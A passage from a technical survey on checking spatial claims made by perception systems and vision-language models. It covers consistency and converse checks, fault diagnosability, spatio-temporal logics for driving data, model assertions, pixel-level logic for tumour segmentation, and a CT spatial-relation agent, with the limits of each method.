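If a program computes all its relations from one list of positions, the relations always pass the check, because those positions satisfy every one of them. Path consistency deletes only relations that no arrangement allows, so it never deletes the ones that hold between these positions, and no set becomes empty. In the arithmetic version, the differences x_A − x_B, x_B − x_C and x_C − x_A always add up to 0, so they cannot all be negative.

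This proof does not use the photograph, so the relations between a detector's boxes would pass even if the boxes were placed at random. The check can expose an error only when the relations come from separate sources, such as classifiers that judge one pair at a time, a VLM's answers to separate questions, or two sensors. Even then, passing is weak evidence that the relations are correct. The 92% of QualiNet's graphs that were free of contradictions may still contain wrong relations.

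Tolerances can make the check fail when nothing is wrong. Suppose the tops of cups A, B and C are at heights of 0, 2 and 4 pixels, and the program treats heights within 3 pixels as equal. Then A equals B and B equals C, but A does not equal C, which the composition table forbids. Rounding each height to a grid before comparing avoids this, because the relations then come from exact comparisons within one set of coordinates.

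### A mirrored scene passes every test

Consistency checks also cannot reveal that a model has swapped left and right everywhere. Mirroring a scene replaces each position x with W − x, where W is the width of the image, so every "left of" becomes "right of" and vice versa. An arrangement satisfies a set of claims exactly when the mirrored arrangement satisfies the mirrored claims, so the two sets of claims are either both consistent or both contradictory.

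The composition table has the same symmetry, since swapping < and > throughout gives the same table. For Allen's relations, mirroring swaps "before" with "after" and "starts" with "finishes", and leaves "during" unchanged. Mirroring doesn't change any of the RCC-8 relations. The same symmetry can also cause a network that learns its symbols from rules to learn two of them the wrong way round, since the rules may fit equally well with the two exchanged.

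An experiment on VLMs shows how a single component could cause such a flip. A VLM cuts the image into patches and gives each one a position code that marks its row and column. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, reversed the column numbers in three models without changing any pixels. The models then gave the answer they would give for a flipped image on 84% to 93% of the left-right questions in CV-Bench, a collection of questions about images. Part of this effect is disruption, because the questions have only two possible answers and shifting the position codes by half the grid also changed most answers. If a model with this fault answered every question as if the image were flipped, its answers would all be consistent with one another.

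An auditor needs one fact from outside the claims to rule out a mirror image. If the flip affects all the claims, checking a single left-of claim against the photograph is enough.

### Contradictions between a VLM's answers

VLMs do contradict themselves when they answer questions separately. The simplest check uses the converse: if A is left of B, then B must be right of A. Cui and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors in their tests gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. A converse check would flag these errors, because the inequalities for "A is left of B" and "B is left of A" add up to 0 ≤ −2, which is impossible. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that text-generating VLMs rarely changed a true-or-false judgement when "left" in the statement became "right".

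Some constraints expose far more errors than others. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested 17 VLMs on linked questions. Proprietary and larger open models almost never contradicted themselves when they gave two distances and then compared them. They did much worse on pairs of questions that swapped the viewer's position with the object being faced, which should produce mirror-image answers. Proprietary models broke this constraint in 10% to 37% of cases when they explored the scene themselves, and some small models did no better than chance.

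A contradiction may also have nothing to do with vision. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), the small VLM Molmo-7B-D received a true statement such as "F is in front of K" in its written reasoning. It then correctly answered 99% of questions that restated the claim, but only 17% of converse questions such as "Is K behind F?" In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), LLaVA-1.6's consistency score when a question swapped the two objects was 91% with an image but 50% with a text version of the task. A converse error therefore doesn't by itself show that the model mislocated an object.

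### SymboUQ: checking a chain of written claims

*SymboUQ* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to language models that reason step by step about space. It takes a written description of a scene, which it treats as true, along with a question and the model's reasoning, and estimates whether the model's final answer is right. To use it on a vision model, an auditor would have to replace the trusted description with a perception output, which may be wrong.

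The program translates each sentence into relations and passes the directional ones to a Bellman-Ford solver, which handles one axis at a time. "Right of" requires equal heights and a horizontal gap of at least 1, while "upper right of" requires a gap of at least 1 on both axes. A separate solver handles relations such as containment, distance and contact. It treats "inside" as transitive but not "near", because the two ends of a chain of near neighbours can be far apart.

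Each claim then receives one of four verdicts. It is *contradicted* if it cannot be true together with the description and the earlier claims. A direction is *entailed* if every other direction is impossible, and any other relation is entailed if it can be derived using the rules. A claim is *unknown* if it is neither contradicted nor entailed. It is *not evaluable* if the earlier claims already conflict, because nothing useful follows from claims that cannot all be true.

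Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a scene in which A is above B, B is right of C, and D is near E:

| Model's claim | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B is right of C | entailed | the description includes it |
| A is upper right of C | entailed | it follows from the first two facts |
| D is near C | unknown | no fact connects D with C |
| The arrangement is now clear | unknown | it contains no relation |
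| A is upper left of C | contradicted | A must be to the right of C |
| Conclusion: A is upper left of C | not evaluable | the previous claim already caused a conflict |

The program can parse five of the six claims, but it can decide only three. Yu and colleagues call a claim's ability to be parsed *symbolizability* and its ability to be decided *semantic determinacy*. An auditor who counts every parsed claim as checked would overestimate how much the program has checked. The verdicts also depend on strict definitions. The program can conclude that A is upper right of C only because "above" means directly above. If "above" allowed a sideways offset, A could be on either side of C, and the claim would be unknown instead of entailed.

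An entailed claim can still depend on claims the model invented. If the description gives no relations among A, B and C, a model may still claim that A is left of B and that B is left of C. The program labels both claims unknown but keeps them as working assumptions, so it labels a later claim that A is left of C as entailed. In the tests, 2.4% of entailed verdicts depended on an unverified claim, compared with 12.9% of contradicted verdicts.

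Yu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The table gives the share of claims that the program could parse, the share of those that it could decide, and two sets of AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a random right answer higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The fixed rule uses only the results of the symbolic check. SymboUQ combines them with signals from the model's internal activations and word probabilities.

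| Benchmark | Parsed | Decided | Fixed rule, four models | SymboUQ, four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StepGame | 78% | 83% | 0.77–0.85 | 0.84–0.95 |
| SpaRTQA | 71% | 41% | 0.45–0.49 | 0.52–0.74 |
| SpaRTUN | 61% | 71% | 0.41–0.47 | 0.60–0.68 |
| SpaceNLI | 67% | 79% | 0.50–0.59 | 0.72–0.79 |
| SpaRP | 71% | 85% | 0.50–0.70 | 0.63–0.91 |

The check works well on its own on StepGame, which consists of chains of directions. On SpaRTQA and SpaRTUN, it is slightly worse than guessing. This may be because the program decided too few claims on SpaRTQA, but that doesn't explain the SpaRTUN result, where it decided 71% of them.

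SymboUQ had the best AUROC in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were Llama on StepGame, where a simpler score based on the constraints reached 0.865 against SymboUQ's 0.852, and Qwen3 on SpaRTQA, where no method did much better than guessing. On average, SymboUQ beat the strongest other method in each combination by about 8%. It had the advantage of using 300 examples with known answers from each benchmark to weight its signals, and an auditor may not have such examples.

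A "contradicted" verdict on a single claim does not reliably mean that the claim is wrong. Reference labels matched 81% to 87% of the program's "entailed" verdicts but only 64% to 74% of its "contradicted" verdicts. One reason is that when a correct claim conflicts with an earlier wrong one, the program marks the later claim as contradicted. The solver itself seems sound, since it correctly classified all 19,234 pairs of true and deliberately altered StepGame relations in a test.

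### Finding the faulty module

Identifying the source of an error takes several overlapping tests. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a 1960s theory about processors that test one another to the modules of a perception system. In a self-driving car, these might be a camera-based motion estimator, a GPS reader and a map. The map module can test the GPS reader, for example, by checking whether the reported position is in the middle of a lake. A working module gives correct test results, but a faulty one may give any result.

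A system is *t-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as there are no more than t of them. With n modules, this holds exactly when three conditions are met:

- n is at least 2t + 1, so that working modules are in the majority.
- At least t other modules test each module.
- For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

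Five modules in a ring, where 1 tests 2, 2 tests 3, and so on until 5 tests 1, can identify one fault but not two. If only module 1 is faulty, module 5 reports it. Module 5 could be the faulty one instead, but then module 4 would have reported it, so the auditor can identify module 1. If module 2 is faulty as well, only module 1 tests it, and module 1's results are unreliable, so the results can look the same as when only module 1 is faulty.

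Counting the tests on each module can overestimate how many faults a system is guaranteed to identify. In an example with eleven localization modules, at least two others test each module, but the system is only 1-diagnosable, meaning it can guarantee identifying only one fault, because one group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group. Adding tests between successive readings can raise this limit. For three modules that report 100 times a second, combining three readings raised it from 1 to 3.

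Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied the idea to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The software detects obstacles separately by camera, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner), and a fourth module fuses the results. For each of the six pairs of outputs, one test compares the number of obstacles, another their positions and a third their classes. The guarantee depends on how the 18 tests behave:

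| Assumption about each test | Faults it can always identify |
| --- | --- |
| It fails whenever anything it covers is faulty | up to 5 |
| It may pass if everything it covers is faulty | up to 3 |
| It may pass whenever anything it covers is faulty | none |

The last assumption describes the tests that are easiest to build. Antonante and colleagues therefore also trained a probabilistic model to estimate which faults best explained the results. It correctly labelled 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent (96.7% for outputs and 83.0% for modules). A simple rule that assigns the fault to the less reliable sensor whenever two disagree reached 92.4%, so most of the benefit came from the tests and a ranking of the sensors. Raising an alarm after any failed test correctly determined whether anything was wrong 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic model.

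Such tests miss errors that the compared sensors share, as happened with a simulated deer. As the car approached, the radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed and raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and the LiDAR both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

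### Predicting what each fault would look like

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that diagnoses faults without needing redundant sensors. The program starts with a list of possible faults and predicts the test results each would produce. The tests measure quantities such as the number of visible landmarks or how far landmarks move between frames. After each observation, the program multiplies each fault's weight by the probability of the observed results under that fault, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

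The program can also choose movements that make the faults easier to tell apart. Han and colleagues simulated a spacecraft with one camera near an asteroid and gave it three possible faults: a fast-moving scene, a damaged lens and too few visible features. Every method they compared identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the method that chose its movements identified mild ones. The approach assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that it is on the list of possible faults.

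A known camera movement could also reveal the mirrored shelf. When a camera turns left, the cups move right in its image, but in a mirrored output they would move left. The program would detect this fault if someone had included it in the list.

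## How are rules over time and over pixels checked?

Relations computed from a single set of boxes never contradict one another, but boxes from successive frames can break a rule about how objects behave. For example, a cup should not vanish from the middle of a shelf and return a moment later, and a cyclist should not turn into a pedestrian. Testing such rules requires a language that can refer to the same object at different times. Other rules concern things without a clear outline, such as a tumour on a brain scan, and require a language that can refer to individual pixels.

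### A logic for recorded boxes

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) for driving data. It cites the 2018 Uber accident in Tempe, Arizona, where different sensors detected a pedestrian but the perception system did not settle on one class, so the car could not predict the pedestrian's path. An earlier logic could express the rule that an object keeps its class, but not that two boxes overlap. STPL extends that logic with a logic of regions.

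The input is a recording in which each frame has a time stamp and a list of objects, each with an identity number, a class, a confidence score and a box. The main notation is:

| Notation | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ∀id, ∃id | for every object in the current frame, for some object in it |
| id@x | pick an object and store the current frame as x |
| τ − x | the seconds that have passed since frame x |
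| □, ◇, ○ | in every frame from now on, in some frame from now on, in the next frame |
| C(id), P(id) | the object's class and confidence |
| σ(id) | the set of points inside the object's box |

Suppose an auditor wants each object's box to keep overlapping its own earlier position for half a second. In STPL this becomes

□ ∀id1@x. □ ∀id2. ((id2 = id1 ∧ τ − x ≤ 0.5) ⇒ σ(id1) ∩ σ(id2) ≠ ∅).

The rule compares one object's boxes in two frames, so it needs two variables for that object. The first, id1, holds the box from frame x, and id2 refers to the object with the same identity number in a later frame. If cup A's box spans 8 to 12 in frame x and 9 to 13 in the later frame, the two boxes share points and the rule holds. If the later box spans 28 to 32 instead, they share none and the rule fails.

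Set operations can also run over time. If a cup's box covers 8 to 12, then 10 to 14, then 11 to 15, the union is 8 to 15, which is everything the cup passed over. The intersection is 11 to 12, the only part the cup covered throughout.

### An object that vanishes

One of the rules that Hekmatnejad and colleagues translated concerns missed detections. In English, if the detector finds an object with high confidence, well away from the image border, and the object is missing from the next frame, then another object must have hidden it. The formula has the same shape:

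□ ∀id1@x. ((confident ∧ away from border ∧ ○ gone) ⇒ hidden).

In slightly simplified notation, its parts are:

- *confident*: P(id1) > 0.8, or whatever threshold the author of the rule prefers.
- *away from border*: the left, right, top and bottom edges of the box all lie inside chosen limits.
- *gone*: ∀id2. (id2 ≠ id1), which means that no object in the frame has the identity number id1.
- *hidden*: some other object id3 has a box that overlaps σ(id1), either in the current frame or in the next one.

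Suppose cup B, at 18 to 22, is missing from the next frame. If cup A has moved to 16 to 20, its box overlaps B's last known box and the rule holds. If A and C have stayed where they were, the rule fails and the monitor reports cup B and the frame number. The auditor then has to find out why the cup is missing. The detector may have missed it, or a hand may have covered it. If a hand covered it and the detector has no class for hands, the report is a false alarm.

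The rule can also miss errors because it accepts any overlap, without checking whether the second object was in front of the first or large enough to hide it. If A's box had overlapped B's by a single pixel, the detector could have lost B without breaking the rule.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the rule to KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives in which people have labelled the road users and graded how much of each one is hidden. They tested whether the other boxes in the scene accounted for the label "largely occluded" and found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 frames, the monitor took less than 2 seconds to flag three frames. Each showed a car whose label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous frame.

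The paper treats the flagged labels as wrong but gives no count of false alarms. KITTI's tracking labels cover eight classes of object, such as cars, vans, cyclists and pedestrians. Hedges are not among them, so a car that disappears behind one would break the rule even if its label were right. The experiment shows that the rule finds places worth checking again, including in data that other researchers use as the correct answers.

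### What a check costs

The monitor splits a formula into its parts and fills in a table of truth values, starting from the last frame and working backwards. This order is efficient because "always p" holds in a frame exactly when p holds there and "always p" holds in the next frame, so each entry needs only the one after it. When a rule stores a frame with @x, the monitor repeats the pass for every frame that x could be. It also has to try every combination of objects. For formulas in which no stored variable is used inside the scope of a later stored frame, the time grows at most in proportion to

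nᵏ × v × L × T² × K × c,

where n is the largest number of objects in a frame, k the number of object variables in use together, v the number of time variables, L the length of the formula and T the number of frames. K is the cost of a set operation, which depends on the resolution, and c is the largest number of frames that a time limit in the rule covers. Without the restriction on stored variables, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

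The exponent k matters most in practice. The vanishing-object rule has three object variables, so doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by up to eight. On 25 artificial frames, Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds with 5 objects per frame, 0.44 seconds with 10, 2.4 seconds with 20, and 20 seconds with 40. Checking the rule on 200 frames of real driving data with up to 24 objects took 47 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. At 25 frames per second, those frames would last 8 seconds, so this version is better suited to checking recordings than to checking live frames in a moving car.

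Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor that runs while the frames arrive. It uses a closely related logic and stores only as many frames as the rule refers to, which for a rule about the previous frame is two. If a rule refers to later frames, the verdict has to wait for them. They connected the monitor to a driving simulator, a YOLO object detector and a tracker, and checked two rules:

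- An object with confidence above 0.8 and away from the image margins must also have been in the previous frame, with confidence above 0.7.
- Each object's box must overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

With ten objects, a check took about 0.6 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for any ordinary camera. The experiments measured only computing time, so they do not show how many of the detector's errors the rules would catch. The first rule will produce some false alarms. For example, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van suddenly appears in the middle of the image, which violates the rule even though the detector is correct.

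The second rule contains a mistake that is easy to make. As printed, it requires that for every object id1, the previous frame contained *some* object id2 for which "if id2 = id1, then the boxes overlap" is true. An if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so any object other than id1 satisfies this. Cup A could jump from one end of the shelf to the other, and the rule would still hold because cup B was in the previous frame. Replacing "some" with "every" fixes the rule. An auditor with no training in logic can find such mistakes by running the monitor on a few made-up frames that should break the rule.

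### Rules written as short programs

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) describe rules that developers write as Python functions, called model assertions. Each assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means it detected no problem.

The best-known example is a rule against flickering boxes. Detectors trained on still photographs often miss a car in one frame of a video and detect it again in the next. To write the rule, a developer supplies a time limit T and a function that gives each box an identity. The library then allows each identity at most one change between present and absent within T seconds. A car that appears, disappears and reappears within that time breaks the rule.

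To estimate precision, Kang and colleagues took 50 random alarms from each rule and checked them by hand. For the rules about road users, they found:

| What the rule flags | Alarms with an error in the detector's output | Alarms with an error in the output or the identities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A box disappears briefly | 96% | 100% |
| A box appears briefly | 88% | 100% |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% | not applicable |
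| Camera and laser scanner disagree | 98% | not applicable |

These are good results, but 50 alarms is a small sample. A rule with all 50 alarms correct could still have a false alarm rate of about 6%. Precision also doesn't count the errors that a rule misses, such as a car that the detector never finds.

The number of false alarms an auditor has to read depends on how often the rule runs. A monitor that follows ten objects at 25 frames per second makes 250 checks a second. If it wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 checks, the auditor gets a false alarm every 40 seconds.

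The rules found errors that an auditor would have missed by reviewing only the least confident boxes. Among the ten most confident errors that each video rule caught, Kang and colleagues found some in boxes around the 94th percentile of confidence. A flickering car has no box in the frame where it is missing, so for the flickering rule they averaged the confidence of the boxes before and after.

The flicker rule needs a high frame rate. Kang and colleagues left it out of their tests on nuScenes because the dataset's labelled frames are half a second apart, long enough for a car to actually disappear behind a truck and reappear.

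The library can also repair what it flags, such as by filling in a missing box from those in neighbouring frames. When Kang and colleagues retrained a traffic-camera detector on such repairs, its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. After such training, a low number of alarms is weaker evidence that the detector is accurate, because the detector was trained to reduce that number. The auditor then needs separate labels or a rule that was not used in the training.

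### Who writes the rules

Kang and colleagues collected their rules from people who had seen the models fail, including engineers at a self-driving company and researchers who analyse television news. A rule for heart recordings came from medical guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation. Under this rule, a classifier should not switch to that diagnosis and back within 30 seconds. Each rule took at most 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions.

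STPL formulas are harder to write than Python functions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call them complex even for experts, and members of the group have since built a Python-like language, PyFoReL, that produces valid formulas. They also expect language models to translate rules from English, but warn that someone would have to check the translations. But a formula has a fixed meaning and a known limit on its running time, while a Python function can do anything, so an auditor has to read its code.

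In either language, whoever writes a rule has to decide how strict to make it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried a rule that an object's confidence score must not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops. Suppose a car's score is 0.7, then 0.9, then 0.64. The rule fails at the second frame, because 0.64 is 29% below 0.9. They considered this too strict and changed the rule to compare later scores only with the score at the object's first appearance. The car now passes, since 0.64 is just above nine tenths of 0.7. The change removes false alarms about cars whose scores vary harmlessly, but it also misses a real drop of 29%.

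### Explaining a lost track

When an object vanishes, a program can look for an explanation instead of just reporting that there isn't one. Inferring something that would account for an observation is called *abduction*. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019) uses it to follow road users through video. The paper's rules are written in answer set programming, where the programmer lists possible facts and constraints, and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them all.

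For each new frame, a detector supplies boxes, and a standard motion filter predicts where each existing track should be. The solver then matches each track to a detection, ends it, pauses it, resumes it or ignores it for the moment. A match requires the same class, sufficient confidence and enough overlap between the predicted and detected boxes. A pause requires an event that explains it, such as the track being hidden behind another, which is allowed only if the two boxes overlap in the right way. Among the combinations that satisfy every condition, the solver prefers those with the most overlap and the fewest tracks that start or end.

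In one example, a car turning left hides a second car. The program records that the second car went behind the first at time step 179. It uses the hidden car's earlier movement to predict that the car will reappear at step 202 in front of the automated vehicle, which could slow down in advance.

Suchan and colleagues compared tracking with and without abduction on KITTI and on MOT 2017, a collection of street videos. Their accuracy score, MOTA, starts at 100% and subtracts missed objects, false boxes and identity switches, where a track jumps from one object to another.

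| Data | Accuracy | Identity switches | Missed objects | False boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI, cars | 45.7% → 50.5% | 1,097 → 165 | 11,182 → 10,439 | 785 → 1,311 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 28.7% → 32.6% | 539 → 115 | 6,119 → 5,477 | 1,261 → 1,899 |
| MOT 2017 | 41.4% → 46.2% | 779 → 800 | 60,164 → 54,421 | 4,877 → 5,195 |

Accuracy rose by four to five points in every case. For KITTI cars, the largest part of the gain came from abduction preventing 932 identity switches. But the number of false boxes rose by two thirds, probably because the program sometimes continues a track after the object has gone. On MOT 2017, identity switches did not fall. The tests used a simple tracker that matches boxes by overlap alone and detectors from 2018 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of the effect of abduction than of how well a present-day system would track.

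The program ran at 34 frames per second on KITTI, but at only about one frame per second with more than 50 heavily overlapping tracks.

Abduction gives the auditor a readable reason for every pause, which the auditor can compare with the video. However, the program can also explain a pause as a missing detection, so it can find some explanation for almost any gap. The repaired tracks may no longer contain the gaps that a monitor for vanishing objects should report, so the auditor should keep the raw detections as well and run the monitor on those.

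### When the identity numbers are wrong

A rule that compares an object with itself at another time depends on the tracker's identity numbers. On KITTI, the tracker that Suchan and colleagues tested switched the identity of a car about once every seven frames without abduction, and still about once every 49 frames with it.

The sample recording that Hekmatnejad and colleagues used to explain STPL contains such a switch. Between the first two frames, 0.04 seconds apart, the left edge of pedestrian 3's box jumps 355 pixels to the right. The new box almost coincides with pedestrian 4's box in the first frame, so the number 3 has evidently passed from one person to another. The recording would violate a rule that each box must overlap its own earlier position, even though both people were walking normally.

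Wrong numbers can also make a rule pass when it should not. Under another rule, an object that leaves the image on the right may return within a second only from the right. In the same recording, the rule's condition was never met because the numbers were mixed up, so the recording passed without the rule being tested.

Kang and colleagues' precision figures have a milder form of the same problem. In 6 of the 50 alarms about briefly appearing boxes, the detector was right and the code that assigned the identities was wrong. These alarms were still useful, but an engineer who blamed the detector would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

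Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that, instead of using identity numbers, the rule can treat any object of the same class whose box overlaps the earlier box as the same object. This works only if the frames are close together in time. In frames half a second apart, a car passing at 10 metres per second moves 5 metres, about its own length, and may not overlap its earlier box. The rule can also match a pedestrian to another who is walking alongside.

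### A logic for pixels

Some medical findings do not fit into bounding boxes. The edge of a brain tumour is a gradual change in brightness, and its shape differs from patient to patient. *VoxLogicA* (Belmonte, Ciancia and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that applies a formula to every pixel of an image and returns a mask of the pixels where the formula is true. The same logic applies to three-dimensional scans, whose pixels are small blocks called voxels.

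The logic starts from *closure*. The closure C(Y) of a set of pixels Y is Y together with all pixels next to it. More generally, a closure operator is any function on sets that meets three conditions: C(∅) = ∅, Y is contained in C(Y), and C(Y ∪ Z) = C(Y) ∪ C(Z). Taking the closure again adds another layer of pixels, whereas in ordinary topology it changes nothing. As with RCC-8, the author has to decide whether diagonal neighbours count as adjacent.

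Formulas combine properties such as "brighter than 0.9" with "and", "not" and three spatial operators:

- *Near p* holds for a pixel in the closure of the pixels where p holds.
- *Reach p through q* holds for a pixel if a path of adjacent pixels leads from it to one where p holds, and q holds for every pixel in between.
- *Within r of p* holds for a pixel whose distance from the nearest pixel with p is at most r. The general version allows any interval of distances.

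Two more operators follow from these. A pixel satisfies touch(p, q) if p holds there and it can reach q through p. The operator grow(p, q) takes all pixels with p and adds those that satisfy touch(q, p), so it extends the p area into any q area that touches it.

Take a single row of eight pixels, with brightness given as a rank between 0 and 1. Call a pixel "hyper" if its rank is at least 0.93 and "very" if it is at least 0.88:

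| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness rank | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| hyper | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| very | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| near hyper | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| within 2 of hyper | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
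| touch(very, hyper) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Pixel 1 satisfies touch(very, hyper) because it can reach pixel 4 through pixels 2 and 3, which are both "very". Pixel 7 is closer to the hyper area than pixel 1, but pixel 6 is dark and blocks the path. Therefore, grow(hyper, very) returns pixels 1 to 5.

A small change in a threshold can have a large effect. If "very" requires a rank of 0.90, pixel 3 no longer qualifies. Pixels 1 and 2 still do, but their path ran through pixel 3, so they drop out too and the result shrinks from five pixels to two.

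The tumour rule uses these operators on FLAIR, a type of MRI scan. It first removes the background, which it defines as dark voxels connected to the image border through other dark voxels. It then ranks the remaining voxels by brightness, because absolute brightness varies between scanners. Finally, it smooths the hyper-bright and very bright areas to remove specks and thin protrusions, and grows the hyper-bright areas into the very bright ones. A doctor who disagrees with the outline can look at the mask from each step and see where a region was gained or lost.

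A rule of this kind expands into a very large formula. One specification of about 30 lines contained roughly a million subformulas, but most were repeats, so storing each result left only about a hundred to compute. Belmonte and colleagues' program analysed a scan of 512 × 512 × 24 voxels in 15 seconds, while its predecessor took about 30 minutes.

### A rule calibrated against a neural network

*VoxLogicA2* (2026) describes a newer version that can train and run a neural network within the same program as the rules. The network is nnU-Net, a widely used system for outlining structures in medical images. Each intermediate result has an identifier computed from the operation and its inputs, so a second auditor can repeat an analysis and reuse stored results. Repeating one set of experiments took 1.4 seconds instead of 52.

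In the first case study, the developers ran the tumour rule in the old and new versions on 40 scans, with 21 thresholds each, and all 840 scores agreed to within 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The new version took 45 seconds when it processed all scans together, compared with 102 seconds for the old one. This comparison matters because an AI model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the engine that executes the rules, while people wrote the rules and a slower reference version of the engine. The agreement is good evidence that the new engine executes the rules correctly, but it does not show whether the rules find tumours.

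In the second case study, the threshold for hyper-bright voxels stays at 0.93, while the best threshold for very bright ones varies from patient to patient. The developers tried 21 values from 0.72 to 0.92 on 20 scans from BraTS 2020, a public collection with outlines drawn by experts. They trained the network on 50 other scans. Each score is a Dice index, which is twice the number of voxels that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes. It ranges from 0 for outlines that share no voxels to 1 for identical outlines.

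| Outline | Compared with | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule, threshold fixed at 0.88 | expert | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.129 |
| Rule, best threshold for each scan | expert | 0.856 | 0.907 | 0.113 |
| Neural network | expert | 0.859 | 0.915 | 0.110 |
| Rule, best threshold for each scan | neural network | 0.850 | 0.926 | 0.187 |

With the best threshold for each scan, the rule scores very close to the network, although it uses one type of scan and the network uses four. But the program found each threshold by comparing the results with the expert's outline, which a new patient does not have. So 0.856 is the best score the rule could reach with these 21 thresholds, and 0.828 is the fairer estimate of its score without the outline.

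The last row is meant to solve this problem. For a new patient, the program chooses the threshold at which the rule agrees best with the network's outline, so it needs no expert. After this calibration, the rule and the network are no longer independent, although the developers describe close agreement as two independent methods finding almost the same tumour. If the network misses the outer part of a tumour, the program will tend to choose a higher threshold that leaves out the same part, and the agreement will look better than it should. The 0.850 measures agreement with the network, and the case study gives no score for the calibrated rule against the experts.

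Calibration changes only one number, so it cannot always make the rule match the network. If none of the 21 thresholds gives a good match, at least one of the two outlines is probably wrong. The large standard deviation in the last row suggests that this happened on a few of the 20 scans, which a doctor should look at first. Good agreement is harder to interpret, because the threshold was chosen to match the network's output. An auditor who wants an independent check on the network should keep the published threshold of 0.88, which does not depend on that output.

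## How well does rule-based checking of spatial claims work in practice?

An exact geometric rule can still return a wrong verdict if a box is in the wrong place or a program misreads the claim. *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in a complete system for CT scans.

### A CT agent that compares organ centres

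The agent takes a cross-section of the abdomen and a question such as "Is the liver left of the spleen?" A VLM manages the conversation and hands the question to a chain of four steps:

1. A parser turns the question into a triple, (liver, left of, spleen). If the parser fails, a VLM does this instead.
2. The program matches both names to the 61 anatomical classes that the detector knows. If a name has no match, it returns an invalid result and records the reason.
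3. The detector, a YOLO network, searches the slice, and the program keeps the most confident box for each organ.
4. The program compares the centres of the two boxes along the horizontal or vertical axis.

The agent, using Qwen2-VL as its VLM, correctly answered 94.1% of 938 questions about patients whose scans the detector had not seen in training. Qwen2-VL alone, given the same image and prompt, scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing. With MedGemma, a smaller medical VLM, the agent scored 91.6%, up from 51.8% for MedGemma alone.

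Abel and colleagues traced each of the better version's 55 errors to the earliest step that failed, as Kamali and colleagues did for SATURN. In 28 cases, a box's centre was far enough off to change the relation. The parser chose the wrong organ or relation in 15, and the detector missed an organ in 12. No error came from the geometry. The MedGemma version used the same detector and comparison but made about 79 errors, so the extra 24 or so probably came from how it handled language.

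These counts leave out failures that happened to produce the right answer. The agent gave no invalid outputs, so it evidently answered yes or no even when the detector had missed an organ. In a test with about as many "yes" as "no" answers, half of those replies would be right by luck. To find out how often each step fails, an auditor would also need to inspect the records behind correct answers.

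### An answer key made with nearly the same rule

The questions come from MIRP, a benchmark that Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Your other Left!* Its answer key also comes from a program, which compared the centres of mass of each organ's mask. TotalSegmentator, a neural network that outlines 117 anatomical structures, supplied the masks.

The agent's last step therefore applies almost the same rule as the answer key, which largely explains why the geometry caused no errors. The 94.1% score measures how well the parser and the detector reproduce the positions TotalSegmentator found, so it would not change if radiologists rejected this definition of "left of" for cases where one organ lies partly above the other.

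Abel and colleagues also trained the detector on boxes they derived from segmentation masks, using the benchmark's training set and more images from the two scan collections behind it. They kept the test patients separate, so the detector could not have memorized the answers. But if those masks came from TotalSegmentator too, as seems likely, the detector would have learned its systematic errors. For example, if TotalSegmentator regularly assigns part of the stomach to the bowel, the detector would tend to do the same, and the result would match the answer key.

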